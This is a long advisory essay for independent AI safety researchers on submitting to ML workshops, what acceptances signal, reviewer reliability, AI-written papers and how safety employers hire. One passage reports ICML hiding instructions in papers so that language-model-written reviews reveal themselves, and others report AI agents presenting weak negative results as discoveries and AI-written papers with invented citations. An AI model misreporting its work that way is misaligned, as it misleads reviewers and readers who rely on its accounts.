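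Reviewers' use of AI matters to authors who don't want a chatbot to read an unpublished draft. ICML's *LLM Policy* has two sets of rules for the main track. One bans reviewers from using language models, and the other allows some uses, such as help with understanding the paper. A workshop at ICML may not apply either set.

Even conference-wide dates aren't always firm. ICML told workshops to notify all authors by 15 May 2026, but AI4GOOD took submissions until 9 May and sent its decisions on 1 June, and the interpretability workshop scheduled its decisions for 12 June. Either ICML moved the date or it didn't enforce it. The delay gave authors more time to write, but those who had to wait until 12 June had only four weeks to arrange a trip to Seoul.

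### Opening an OpenReview account without an institution

OpenReview checks accounts because people have created false profiles to review papers under another name. The check is instant for most academics because OpenReview recognises their email address. Somebody who signs up with Gmail has to wait for staff to check the profile. *Signing up for OpenReview*, the service's guide, gives two weeks as the maximum, but NeurIPS warns that it can take "two weeks or more".

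OpenReview's sign-up form has an option for people without an employer. According to *I am an Independent Researcher, how do I sign up?*, applicants should choose "Independent Researcher" as their current position, and OpenReview then fills in the institution fields automatically. They must also add an entry from another institution, such as an earlier job or degree, to their career and education history. OpenReview rejects profiles without one. It also asks people not to list an old university post as their current one, since this can cause delays.

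An independent researcher with an unrelated job, such as a software developer who studies alignment in the evenings, has a quicker route. If the employer is a company with its own email domain, OpenReview recommends signing up with the work email and job title. The researcher may want to ask the employer first, since their profile will show the company's name.

Everyone else can help their case with a homepage, which should show their name, affiliation and the email address they registered with. It can be a personal site, a Google Scholar profile or a GitHub page. *Expediting Profile Activation* also recommends including career details. A social media account under a screen name doesn't count, so someone known on LessWrong only by a pseudonym can't rely on that reputation.

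None of this should stop a competent person from submitting a paper. Unlike getting an arXiv endorsement, submitting to a workshop doesn't require persuading an established researcher first.

Reviewing duties are a smaller obstacle than newcomers may fear. ICML's main track exempts a submission from its reviewing requirement if no author is qualified to review. The interpretability and AI4GOOD workshops relied on volunteer reviewers, and AI4GOOD gave awards to the best. A first-time author with a relevant paper can volunteer too, and will learn a lot about what makes a submission hard to follow.

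### What an earlier forum post does to anonymous review

Workshops differ on whether reviewers see the authors' names. AI for Peace used single-blind review, so reviewers could see them. AI4GOOD used double-blind review and asked authors to anonymise their papers fully. An author who has already published the work on LessWrong under their own name may worry that they have broken the anonymity rules.

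Posting a preprint usually doesn't break a workshop's anonymity rules. ICML says that material already online doesn't breach its main track's double-blind policy, even if a reviewer could use it to identify the authors, and it asks reviewers not to search for such material. The Open Finance Lab also allowed preprints under double-blind review. Workshops can set their own rules, but one that welcomes unfinished work would exclude many likely authors if it banned papers already posted online.

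ICML rejects submitted papers that reveal their authors' identities, whether openly or by implication. The bracket author should leave out their name, the acknowledgements and any link to a code repository under their own account, and upload an anonymous copy of the code. If the paper builds on an earlier post that reports a different result, the author can cite the post as they would cite a stranger's. If the post reports the same result, it's safer to leave it out during review and add the link after acceptance, because citing it as somebody else's work would make the paper look like a copy.

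Reviewers may still work out who wrote an anonymous paper. Many people who review for an interpretability workshop also read LessWrong, and someone who remembers a post about closing brackets will recognise the paper from its abstract. A new title can delay this slightly. If hardly anyone read the post, the author stays anonymous, so this mainly affects people who are already well known on the forum.

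Double-blind review helps unknown authors because reviewers who can't see names can't mark a paper down because its author has no university affiliation, or favor another because it comes from Google DeepMind. An author who uploads a draft with "Independent Researcher" under the title loses that advantage and risks rejection.

### Places, visas and attendance rules

Acceptance doesn't cover an author's travel costs, and at NeurIPS 2026 it doesn't fully guarantee a registration. NeurIPS reserves one registration per accepted workshop paper, in the city where the workshop meets, but only once the organisers have uploaded the paper to the NeurIPS site and linked it to the authors' accounts. If the organisers miss the deadline, the authors have to compete with everyone else for places. Even when a place is reserved, the other co-authors have to compete for theirs, first come, first served, with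 a separate waiting list for each city.

General registration for Sydney and Atlanta opened on 3 September, almost four weeks before workshop decisions were due. Authors who wanted to be sure of a place could register early, and NeurIPS gave full refunds until 4 November.

People who need a visa have more reason to act early. For Atlanta, NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* advises workshop authors to buy a registration, generate an invitation letter and apply before they know whether their paper has been accepted. Authors who wait for the decision will very likely not hear about the visa in time. For Sydney, the page recommends applying at least six to eight weeks before travelling. The decision deadline of 29 September was ten weeks before the first workshops there, so authors who applied at once had a little time to spare.

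Researchers who apply for a visa early have to pay for the conference before they know whether it will accept their paper. NeurIPS extends its cancellation deadline for early visa applicants. In 2026, ICLR refunded the fee for people who had applied for a visa before 14 March and had been refused or were still waiting for an answer. Independent researchers may also find the paperwork harder. For a US visa, NeurIPS suggests bringing proof that you can pay for the trip and that you will return home to a job or a course of study. Someone living on savings may have neither an employer's letter nor a student record, and would have to rely more on family ties and bank statements.

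All three conferences want authors to come in person, with some exceptions. NeurIPS 2026 workshops can have at most one hour of remote presentations, and only for unforeseen emergencies. ICML doesn't support virtual workshops but asks organisers to put the contents online. ICLR suggests that organisers display posters or show recorded videos for authors who can't be there. The AI4GOOD workshop at ICML planned to accommodate remote presenters, but anyone chosen to give a talk had to do so in person. An author who can't travel should ask the organisers about posters before submitting, or find a co-author who can go.

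### Fees and financial aid

Fees depend on the ticket and the buyer's affiliation. ICLR's pricing page calculates the total from the buyer's affiliation and chosen sessions. In 2026, ICLR offered one-day workshop passes, which let authors attend without paying for the main conference. NeurIPS sells workshop tickets for each of its three cities and a virtual-only pass.

The category names can mislead people without an institution. NeurIPS defines "Non-Academic" as anyone whose expenses a company or other non-academic institution reimburses. Independent researchers who pay for the trip themselves don't fit that definition, so it's worth asking before paying a company rate. Recent graduates may qualify for ICLR's student rate, which covers anyone who was a student when they submitted an accepted workshop paper.

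The ticket is often the smaller part of the bill for someone flying to another continent, and financial aid covers the rest unevenly.

| Programme | Who can expect help | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Students and other early-career contributors, including authors of workshop and tiny papers | Registration, up to six hotel nights, or both; travel costs of similar value instead |
| ICML 2026 | | Registration and seven hotel nights, or a virtual registration; no travel money |
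| NeurIPS 2025 | Students and junior postdocs with conference papers first; then, if money remains, people in hardship, first-time attendees and others | Registration, a hotel stay, or both |

ICLR's programme suits independent researchers best, because it explicitly includes workshop authors and can pay for a flight. In 2025, the NeurIPS programme gave independent researchers low priority unless they were also students. Its applications closed by 3 October, less than two weeks after the last workshop decisions.

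AI4GOOD's organisers told authors to apply for ICML's financial aid whether or not their papers were accepted, because acceptance was very unlikely to affect the decision. The organisers also had their own travel money, some for under-represented groups and some from the Cooperative AI Foundation for people with accepted papers on cooperation between AI systems. ICML gives every workshop five free registrations, but these usually go to the invited speakers.

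Volunteering is a more dependable way to save the fee. ICML 2026 refunded the price of a full registration, including the tutorials and the main conference, to volunteers who worked two shifts of about four hours each. They had to buy the ticket first and find their own hotel. Applications closed on 18 May, two weeks before AI4GOOD's decisions and almost four weeks before the interpretability workshop's, so authors had to apply before they knew whether they would have a poster to present.

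## What does a workshop acceptance show about its author?

An employer who reads "accepted at a NeurIPS workshop" on an application learns something about the applicant, but probably less than the applicant hopes. To illustrate with assumed numbers, suppose 100 people each submit a paper they wrote alone, and 20 of them are strong researchers. Workshops accept 85% of the strong researchers' papers and 55% of the others', while main tracks accept 45% and 12%, respectively.

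| | Workshop | Main track |
|---|---|---|
| Strong authors accepted | 20 × 0.85 = 17 | 20 × 0.45 = 9 |
| Other authors accepted | 80 × 0.55 = 44 | 80 × 0.12 = 9.6 |
| Strong share of accepted authors | 17 ÷ 61 ≈ 28% | 9 ÷ 18.6 ≈ 48% |
| Strong share of rejected authors | 3 ÷ 39 ≈ 8% | 11 ÷ 81.4 ≈ 14% |

In this example, a workshop acceptance raises the chance that an author is strong from 20% to about 28%, and a main-track acceptance raises it to about 48%. The example's overall acceptance rates, 61% for the workshop and 19% for the main track, are roughly realistic. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025) puts typical rates at 60–80% for workshops and 20–30% for the leading main tracks. The example's separate rates for strong and other authors are guesses.

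How much an acceptance raises the chance that an author is strong depends on the ratio of strong authors' acceptance rate to other authors'. A workshop that accepted 17% of strong authors and 11% of the others would look much more exclusive, but getting in would still raise the chance only to 28%. A rejection in the earlier example would be more informative, since only 8% of the rejected authors are strong, but applicants don't list their rejections.

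The calculation includes only the evidence from the reviewers' decision. If strong researchers are also more likely to finish and submit a paper, the chance that someone with a workshop paper is a strong researcher is higher than 28%.

Acceptance is weaker evidence of an author's ability when people write in teams. Suppose half the strong authors and half the others write with a mentor whose papers are accepted 85% of the time, whoever the co-author is. The workshop still accepts 17 strong authors, but it now accepts 70% of the others, or 56 people. The chance that an accepted author is strong falls to 17 ÷ 73, or about 23%, hardly better than knowing nothing. First authorship is better evidence, but an employer still can't tell from a list of names who had the idea or fixed the experiment.

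### How often reviewers disagree

The best evidence on the reliability of these decisions comes from the NeurIPS main track. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Of the 166 papers that went through the whole process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

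Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, later looked for the cause. They modelled each score as the sum of three parts,

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ,

where *f*ᵢ is the quality of paper *i* that all reviewers can see, *b*ⱼ is how generous reviewer *j* generally is, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts came out at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the chairs had corrected for generosity, about half of the remaining variation in scores was personal opinion.

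Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often other researchers had cited the papers in the seven years since. Among accepted papers, scores and citations were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05, with an error of about the same size). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones, and advised the field to put less weight on papers at top conferences when judging individual researchers.

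Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment on 882 papers at NeurIPS 2021. Reviewers didn't know that a second committee had the same paper, but authors knew and answered both sets of reviews. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with 35.1% if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, compared with about 77% by chance.

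When the organisers asked the senior reviewers about the papers the committees had disagreed on, 48% of their answers were that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work, that the other had missed. The experiment was also flawed because some authors put much more effort into answering the friendlier set of reviews.

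Later evidence is less direct. In *The Review Lottery* (2026), the independent researcher Huang fitted a statistical model to 134,912 public reviews from ICLR's main track between 2017 and 2025 and used it to simulate pairs of committees. Huang estimated that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers and found no robust trend over the nine years. The model probably slightly overstates how consistent reviewing is. With four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9% disagreement for NeurIPS 2021, but the actual figure, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6%.

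None of these studies covers workshops. Huang describes the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements, so nobody seems to have sent a workshop's submissions to two committees. Workshop reviewers may agree more because they know the topic, or less because they work quickly and usually without rebuttals. If the experiment were repeated at a workshop, a high acceptance rate could also make disagreement look misleadingly low. Two committees that each accepted 61% of papers at random would reject only 39% of each other's choices, which looks better than the NeurIPS results even though the decisions would be worthless.

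Reviewer disagreement shouldn't lower the 28% any further, because it is already one of the reasons for assuming that strong and weaker authors have fairly similar acceptance rates.

### Papers written by AI systems

In 2025 the company Sakana AI tested a workshop's standards using its AI Scientist-v2, a system that comes up with an idea, writes and runs the code, and writes the paper. With the agreement of the organisers and ICLR's leadership, the company submitted three of the system's papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop for surprising and negative results that received 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some papers might be AI-generated and could opt out of reviewing them, but they didn't know which ones they were.

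One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions and above the bar for acceptance. The other two scored lower and didn't get in. Sakana then withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed beforehand.

The accepted paper tried to make a network better at combining familiar parts in new ways by penalising large changes in its internal representation from one step to the next. The penalty didn't help. The reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result but wanted a better explanation of why the idea should have worked. One reviewer rated their own confidence 2 out of 5, which means they quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

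When Yamada and colleagues checked the code themselves, they found that about 57% of the examples overlapped between the training and test sets. A network can do well on such a test by remembering answers, so the results may not mean much. Neither of the two reviews they published mentions the problem. The bracket experiment could pass review in the same way with a bug that switched off the wrong component, if the paper clearly described the intended experiment.

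In Sakana's test, people picked three of about 40 ideas the system had suggested, ran each one several times, and submitted the best paper from each set, so the test doesn't show how often such a system succeeds. Yamada and colleagues compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out.

Soon afterwards, Intology reported that its AI system Zochi had also had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language research, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviews. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that such successes are weak evidence of research ability, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only those accepted.

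In one test, researchers gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each one. The original authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small, artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as discoveries. The test covered only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since improved on.

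By September the reported scores were much higher. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that an automated reviewer passed 72.1% of its system's papers, and that on average they scored higher than the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. But automated reviewers may be too generous. In *MLReplicate* (2026), an automated process accepted 10 of 37 AI-written papers, and human experts then judged those ten much more harshly.

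What an acceptance shows also depends on what the reviewer can see. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that 117 papers by AI agents looked competitive when a reviewer had only the manuscript, but none reached the level of a top conference once reviewers inspected the code and results behind them. A workshop reviewer with three papers to review in a few weeks will mostly judge the manuscript, so current systems can probably write papers that many workshops would accept.

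Main-track reviewers are stricter, but they miss problems too. Fortune (2026) reported in January that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, had found invented citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025. About half of those papers also seemed to be largely AI-written.

### How conferences responded in 2026

The NeurIPS position-paper track had the strictest rule. For 2026 it required people to write the papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. NeurIPS (2026) announced in June that the track would reject 178 submissions, or 18.4%, for breaking this rule. It asked for evidence of how another 123 had been written, such as an online document whose version history included a draft from before any AI use.

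The track's chairs said a person could in principle check every line an AI wrote. But a reviewer can't tell whether the author has done so, and ends up doing the checking. The chairs relied on a detector called Pangram, which found no AI-generated papers among 159 from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT existed. In a small test, it also didn't flag proofread or lightly edited text as AI-generated.

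The track normally rejected a paper outright if the detector flagged at least 90% of it, but the threshold fell to 80% for authors who had submitted several papers alone. Independent researchers without colleagues are the most likely to submit this way, so they have a good reason to keep dated drafts.

ICLR is more permissive and lets authors use language models if they disclose it and take responsibility for the output. ICML focused on reviewers. According to Library Learning Space (2026), it rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because their authors had broken its AI rules when reviewing other people's work. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers they sent out, so that reviews written by a language model would contain telltale signs.

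Some reviewers use a chatbot to write their reviews. According to daily.dev's summary of a Nature report, 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated, compared with 1% of papers. An employer who assumes that experts read and liked an accepted paper will sometimes be wrong, because the reviewers may not have read it.

### What happens when papers are cheap

If papers are quick to produce, authors can keep submitting them until one is accepted. Suppose each of the 100 people now submits three papers to workshops, each paper has the same chance of acceptance as before, and the decisions are independent. Then 99.7% of the strong authors (1 − 0.15³) and 91% of the others (1 − 0.45³) get at least one paper accepted. That makes about 20 strong authors and 73 others, so having a workshop paper raises the chance that someone is strong from 20% to only about 22%.

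A main-track acceptance also becomes weaker evidence when authors make several attempts, but it starts out stronger. With three attempts each, 83% of the strong authors and 32% of the others succeed at least once, and the chance that an author with an acceptance is strong falls from 48% to about 40%. These figures assume that each decision is independent. The true decline is probably smaller for authors who resubmit the same work, because a bad paper stays bad. The assumption is more accurate for someone who can produce a new paper for every deadline.

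Large numbers of generated papers can also make conferences less selective among genuine ones. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) points out that main tracks keep their acceptance rates stable. The rate at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, averaged 29.5% from 2021 to 2025, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. A conference that gets 1,000 genuine papers and accepts 25% of them has room for 250. If somebody adds 1,000 worthless papers and the conference still accepts 25%, it has room for 500, and half of the genuine papers can get in. A workshop that is short of poster space can't accept more papers in this way, so bad papers mainly waste its reviewers' time.

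A paper used to be fairly good evidence that its author at least understood it. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research, picked ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review and asked their authors to discuss them. *AI代写论文露馅？* (机器之心, 2026) reports that one author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one didn't turn up. Shah spoke to the other seven, and three couldn't answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or where the paper supported a claim in its abstract. Shah had chosen bad papers, so the proportion is weak evidence about authors in general. But the exercise suggests that a short conversation can show whether an author understands a paper, which an acceptance doesn't.

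### One author with 113 papers

In December 2025 The Guardian reported on Kevin Zhu, who had recently finished a bachelor's degree in computer science at Berkeley and said he had written 113 AI papers that year. According to *Artificial intelligence research has a slop problem, academics say* (2025), 89 of them were on the programme of a leading conference that week. Zhu runs Algoverse, a mentoring company for high-school and college students, many of whom are co-authors on the papers. Futurism reports that Algoverse charges $3,325 for a 12-week online course, during which students are expected to submit work to AI conferences.

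Hany Farid, a professor at Berkeley, wrote on LinkedIn that he couldn't carefully read 100 technical papers in a year, let alone help write them. According to Briefly's summary of the report, Zhu replied that he at least helps review the methods and experimental design of each proposal, and reads and comments on the full draft before submission.

That is barely possible. A total of 113 papers in a year is about one every three days, and spending ten hours on each would take 1,130 hours, more than half of a normal working year. Many senior scientists put their names on papers for similar work. But even if the reply is entirely accurate, an employer can't learn much about Zhu's research or the student's from seeing Zhu's name on a paper.

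In the LessWrong discussion *If one program gives off feelings*, a commenter who had considered joining Algoverse called it "pay-to-play" and put the chance of getting a paper into a NeurIPS workshop through it at about 70%. Responding to a claim that the numbers were a "rounding error", the commenter also counted Zhu as a co-author on 10 of the 223 papers at one 2025 workshop. These figures come from a critic. If the 70% estimate is right, it is close to the usual acceptance rate for workshops, so the course may be helping students mainly by getting them to finish and submit a paper.

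A 17-year-old who has run a real experiment, written it up and answered questions about it has learned something and done more than most. But in Spence's theory, a credential works as a signal when it costs weak candidates more than strong ones. A course fee costs both the same, so it sorts people by whether they can afford $3,325. An applicant from such a course can still stand out by explaining the experiment and showing which parts of the code they wrote.

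### The case for workshops

Workshop review still has value, and its specialist reviewers may be an advantage over the main track. ICLR (2026) needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people for its main track, more than four each on average. Kirgis and colleagues note that conferences of this size match papers to reviewers by computer, and that some reviewers are inexperienced or come from other areas. Some of the disagreements at NeurIPS 2021 arose because only one committee knew about similar earlier work, so having specialists could matter a great deal.

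Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers are good at identifying poor papers, and a workshop that accepts two thirds of its submissions mostly needs them to do that. This argument for workshops is weaker now that an AI system can give a badly designed experiment a polished write-up, which makes a poor paper harder to recognize.

The reviewers' comments can help even when the decision is uninformative. The reviewers of Sakana's paper missed the overlapping data, but they sensibly suggested testing the idea on other kinds of network and on less artificial tasks. A reviewer of the bracket paper might ask whether the same component closes square brackets, which the author could test in an afternoon.

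An outside opinion is particularly useful to someone who works alone, because authors judge their own work poorly. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the typical author at NeurIPS 2021 expected a 70% chance of acceptance, when the actual rate was about 26%. In a laboratory, a colleague might have lowered that estimate before the author submitted the paper.

Meeting people at the workshop may help an author more than the line on a CV. A conversation at the poster can lead to a collaboration or a reference. A reference from someone who has questioned the author about the work is better evidence about the author than the acceptance is. But the author has to be able to travel to the workshop.

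Orals, spotlights and prizes are harder to get than posters, so they should be stronger signals. Suppose the workshop in the first example gives a talk to one in 10 of the strong authors it accepts and one in 50 of the others. Then about two thirds of the speakers are strong authors (1.7 ÷ 2.58).

At NeurIPS 2021, two committees reviewed the same set of papers. One chose 29 for an oral or a spotlight and the other chose 25, and they agreed on only three. That is more than chance would produce, but the other committee rejected 26 of those 54 choices (48%) from the conference. For ordinary posters the figure was 51%, so papers that one committee chose for an oral or a spotlight were only slightly more likely to be accepted by the other. The numbers are small, and the main track's organisers also considered how many people a talk would interest. Workshop organisers who know the field well may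 choose better, but no experiment has tested that.

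## How do employers weigh papers against blog posts?

Most employers in AI safety accept either papers or blog posts as evidence that someone can do research. A few senior jobs require published papers, and several other job advertisements don't mention publications. Applicants who pass the first screening then face tests, interviews and reference checks, which seem to matter more than where their work appeared.

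### What employers asked for in 2026

Anthropic tells applicants to put interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their resume, according to its careers page as of November 2026, *Shape how AI meets the world*. About half of its technical staff had no previous machine learning experience, and about half have doctorates.

Papers get a little more weight in Anthropic's advertisements for particular jobs. In January 2026, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* listed experience writing research papers among the things strong candidates in San Francisco may have. Applicants didn't need formal credentials. Anthropic used the same wording for London. In *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, the company wanted a strong research record in any field and some work on interpretability. It also wanted people who like writing up their results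 "even when they're null". A physicist with ten physics papers could use the bracket experiment, even as a forum post, to show work on interpretability.

Anthropic didn't list papers among the criteria for its Fellows Program, which had a deadline of 12 January 2026. It required fluency in Python and counted open-source contributions as an advantage.

OpenAI's criteria varied by team. As of June 2026, it wanted a senior researcher for *Researcher, Misalignment Research* with at least four years' experience and a strong research record, which could include publications, open-source projects and important internal work. OpenAI didn't mention past publications in three other advertisements. For *Researcher, Alignment Science* (June), it asked for hands-on experience with large models and a record of solving technical problems, for example in programming contests or research projects. For *Researcher,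 Alignment CoT Monitorability* (August), on a team that studies whether people can monitor a model's written-out reasoning, it wanted depth in alignment, interpretability or a related field. Applicants for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* (September) didn't need earlier safety work.

An employer that doesn't mention papers may still value them, because anyone who claims depth in interpretability has to prove it, and a good paper or post would do that.

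Google DeepMind distinguished more sharply between senior scientists and engineers. Its minimum qualifications for *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* (2026), posted in June, included six years' experience and at least one paper at a machine-learning conference or in a journal. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026), posted in August for a job on the company's main alignment team, required a relevant degree or equivalent experience, three years of software or machine-learning work, and experience of working with research teams, with no mention of papers.

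In an undated advertisement for *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*, Google DeepMind counted papers at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML as an advantage. In another undated advertisement, for *Research Scientist, Alignment*, it asked for a doctorate or equivalent practical experience and counted research experience in alignment as an advantage.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treated papers and blog posts as equals when hiring for a team that studies how to keep evaluations of AI systems reliable as the systems become less transparent. Its job advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed on 24 May 2026, required a record of good work in "technical publications, blog posts, or other publicly visible contributions". AISI's alignment red team, which was hiring in March, required at least one substantial research project with a good deal of engineering, according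 to *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. But *Sub Team Lead*, an advert online in May for someone to lead a sub-team on AI control, required peer-reviewed papers at top machine-learning venues.

| How the employer treated past papers | Openings |
|---|---|
| Required | AISI, *Sub Team Lead* (May 2026); Google DeepMind, senior staff safety scientist (June 2026) |
| One of several accepted kinds of evidence | AISI, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (May 2026); OpenAI, misalignment research (June 2026) |
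| Stated advantage | Anthropic, Alignment Science (January 2026); Google DeepMind, Gemini Safety scientist (undated) |
| Not mentioned | Anthropic Fellows (January 2026); OpenAI, alignment science (June 2026), monitoring of reasoning (August 2026) and agent safety (September 2026); Google DeepMind, alignment engineer (August 2026) |

It's unclear whether a workshop paper would satisfy Google DeepMind's minimum of one conference or journal paper. The paper passed review at a conference venue, but it isn't in the proceedings, so a strict recruiter could reasonably decide it doesn't count. Either way, applicants should write "workshop" next to the conference's name, because a recruiter who later finds out that "NeurIPS 2026" meant a workshop may doubt the rest of the application.

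Papers also can't replace years of work experience where an employer requires them. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, which counted openings directly from organisations' hiring systems, found an explicit minimum in 11 of 69 AI safety roles, with a median of four years. Employers had more room for judgement in the other 58. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, spoke to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* and concluded that they wanted a strong track record, which could come from years of professional experience or from "a few impressive projects".

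### From application to offer

The best description of a whole selection process comes from a fellowship, MATS. An unsigned analysis of its applications, dated 10 May 2026, describes how MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows and tests which parts of the process worked.

About 2,200 people applied. A language model first removed applicants who were clearly below the minimum, and MATS then used language models to score the rest. For experimental research, the score was

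score = 0.50·*mR* + 0.35·*T* + 0.15·*S*,

where *R* stands for research skills, *T* for technical execution and *S* for soft skills. The multiplier *m* was 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they had applied for, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and 0.60 if it was in a distant one.

The multiplier can matter more than the quality of the research. If two applicants both get 6 out of 10 for technical execution and soft skills, one who gets 8 for research in a distant field ends up with 5.4 (0.5 × 0.6 × 8 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.15 × 6), while one who gets 6 for research in exactly the right field ends up with 6.0. An applicant with a modest interpretability project could therefore outrank someone with a better publication record in another subject.

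Since a language model did the first reading, applicants couldn't count on it to recognise a well-known forum post or run their code. They would have done well to state the bracket result, and what they did to get it, in the application itself. A long list of courses and reading groups would have helped much less. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tested how well the number of such activities predicted which applicants mentors would later choose to rank. Given one ranked and one unranked applicant, the count would identify the ranked one 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The analysis suggests instead asking applicants what they have built, published or contributed.

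About 600 applicants reached the next stage, where groups of mentors read applications and ranked the people they wanted. A paper or repository probably helps most here, because an interpretability mentor can open the notebook and judge the experiment. Interpretability mentors weighted mathematics and research skills heavily, while AI control mentors cared more about software engineering and soft skills. MATS made about 120 offers.

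Nanda, who is also a MATS mentor, ran his own selection process, for which many applicants new to interpretability spent a weekend on a small project. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* found that some of the people he advanced were below the cutoff on the central score, but it couldn't determine whether he was right about them. His process does show that an expert reviewing new work may choose people whom a scored application would have eliminated.

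Employers tend to set a test next. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, said in *Member of Technical Staff, Research* (March 2026) that it evaluates candidates mainly through work tests. In June it listed the usual components as a code screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews and an in-person trial, though not every candidate does all of them. Anthropic uses live coding in its technical interviews and lets candidates look things up. A publication can't replace any of this, but practice debugging experiments should help.

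MATS also tried testing research taste, the ability to tell which projects are worth doing. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that the first half of the test slightly improved predictions of whom the mentors would rank. In a sample of 394 people, an improvement that small could have been due to chance.

Interviewers and candidates can discuss a paper or post in the interview. Selection for the Anthropic Fellows Program includes a research discussion. An interviewer could ask the bracket author why they compared the component with a random one, or what result would have changed their mind.

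References may carry the most weight. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They were short of senior staff to supervise newcomers, so a bad hire was a serious problem. They thought the strongest evidence was having worked with the candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, and found this much more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were little use, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

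MATS's own selection fits that account. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation (49 of 250), compared with 7.2% of the others. The referee may not have caused the difference, since people with such a referee have usually worked in the field already and may be better prepared. Still, an independent researcher may gain more from a co-author who can describe how they work than from the paper they wrote together.

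Even a strong candidate can fail at every stage. One researcher who ran several hiring rounds at Apollo Research, a safety organisation that evaluates AI models, assumed in 2022 that a doctorate in machine learning and wide reading about AI safety would make it easy to find a job. The researcher explains in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* that this was wrong because there were far more good applicants than positions. The 2025 interviews describe a similar shortage of places for junior researchers.

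### Grants and doctorates

Grant-makers' decisions have also affected who can stay in a fellowship. For the extension of its early 2024 programme, MATS considered a mentor's endorsement, independent funding (usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy) and the quality of the applicant's research plan. It accepted 72% of the 50 fellows who applied. Papers weren't a criterion, though a published result could make a research plan more convincing. So could a forum post, especially if the plan continues its work.

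Nanda has recommended Open Philanthropy's early-career funding to people who want to move into interpretability. These grants pay for time to learn, so requiring a long publication record from every applicant would make little sense.

The available evidence on doctoral admissions comes from economics. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) examines admissions to economics doctorates from 2013 to 2019. Subjective ratings and features of the recommendation letters together mattered more than scores on a standard entrance test. Machine-learning departments may weigh papers more heavily than economics departments do. But if letters matter in both fields, a single-author preprint can't make up for an independent researcher's lack of a supervisor to write one.

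### What selectors advise

In September 2025 Nanda told newcomers to interpretability that public research is their best credential. He wrote that if the research is good enough, it doesn't matter whether they did it in a prestigious doctoral programme or on their own. He expects hiring managers to look for evidence that is hard to fake, as in Spence's theory of signals. Public work can also show productivity and conscientiousness, which Nanda finds very hard to judge in an interview.

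Nanda mildly favours papers over posts. He says an arXiv paper is much easier for strangers to assess than a blog post, and not much extra work if the post is already good. The claim about extra work looks optimistic compared with the 150 hours that Rice and Manheim spent before language models could help. He also thinks that beginners overestimate how good a paper has to be for arXiv or a workshop, and that the workshop standard is much lower than the main track's. He says interpretability researchers care less about peer review than most academics do.

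Applicants also need to explain what they did. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that he gets more emails than he can answer and wants senders to begin with their most impressive work. He is often more interested in a specific contribution to a paper, or a major one to a useful open-source library, than in membership of a particular lab. The bracket author, for example, could write "I found the component, wrote the code and ran the controls" instead of only giving the paper's title.

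Some employers put less emphasis on papers. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, from September 2025, reports what 38 people running AI safety organisations said about hiring. They strongly encouraged applicants to work in public, for example through blogs, posts, comments, videos and useful software. The survey gives no response rate. It also covered policy and operations as well as research, so the advice may be less suitable for aspiring research scientists.

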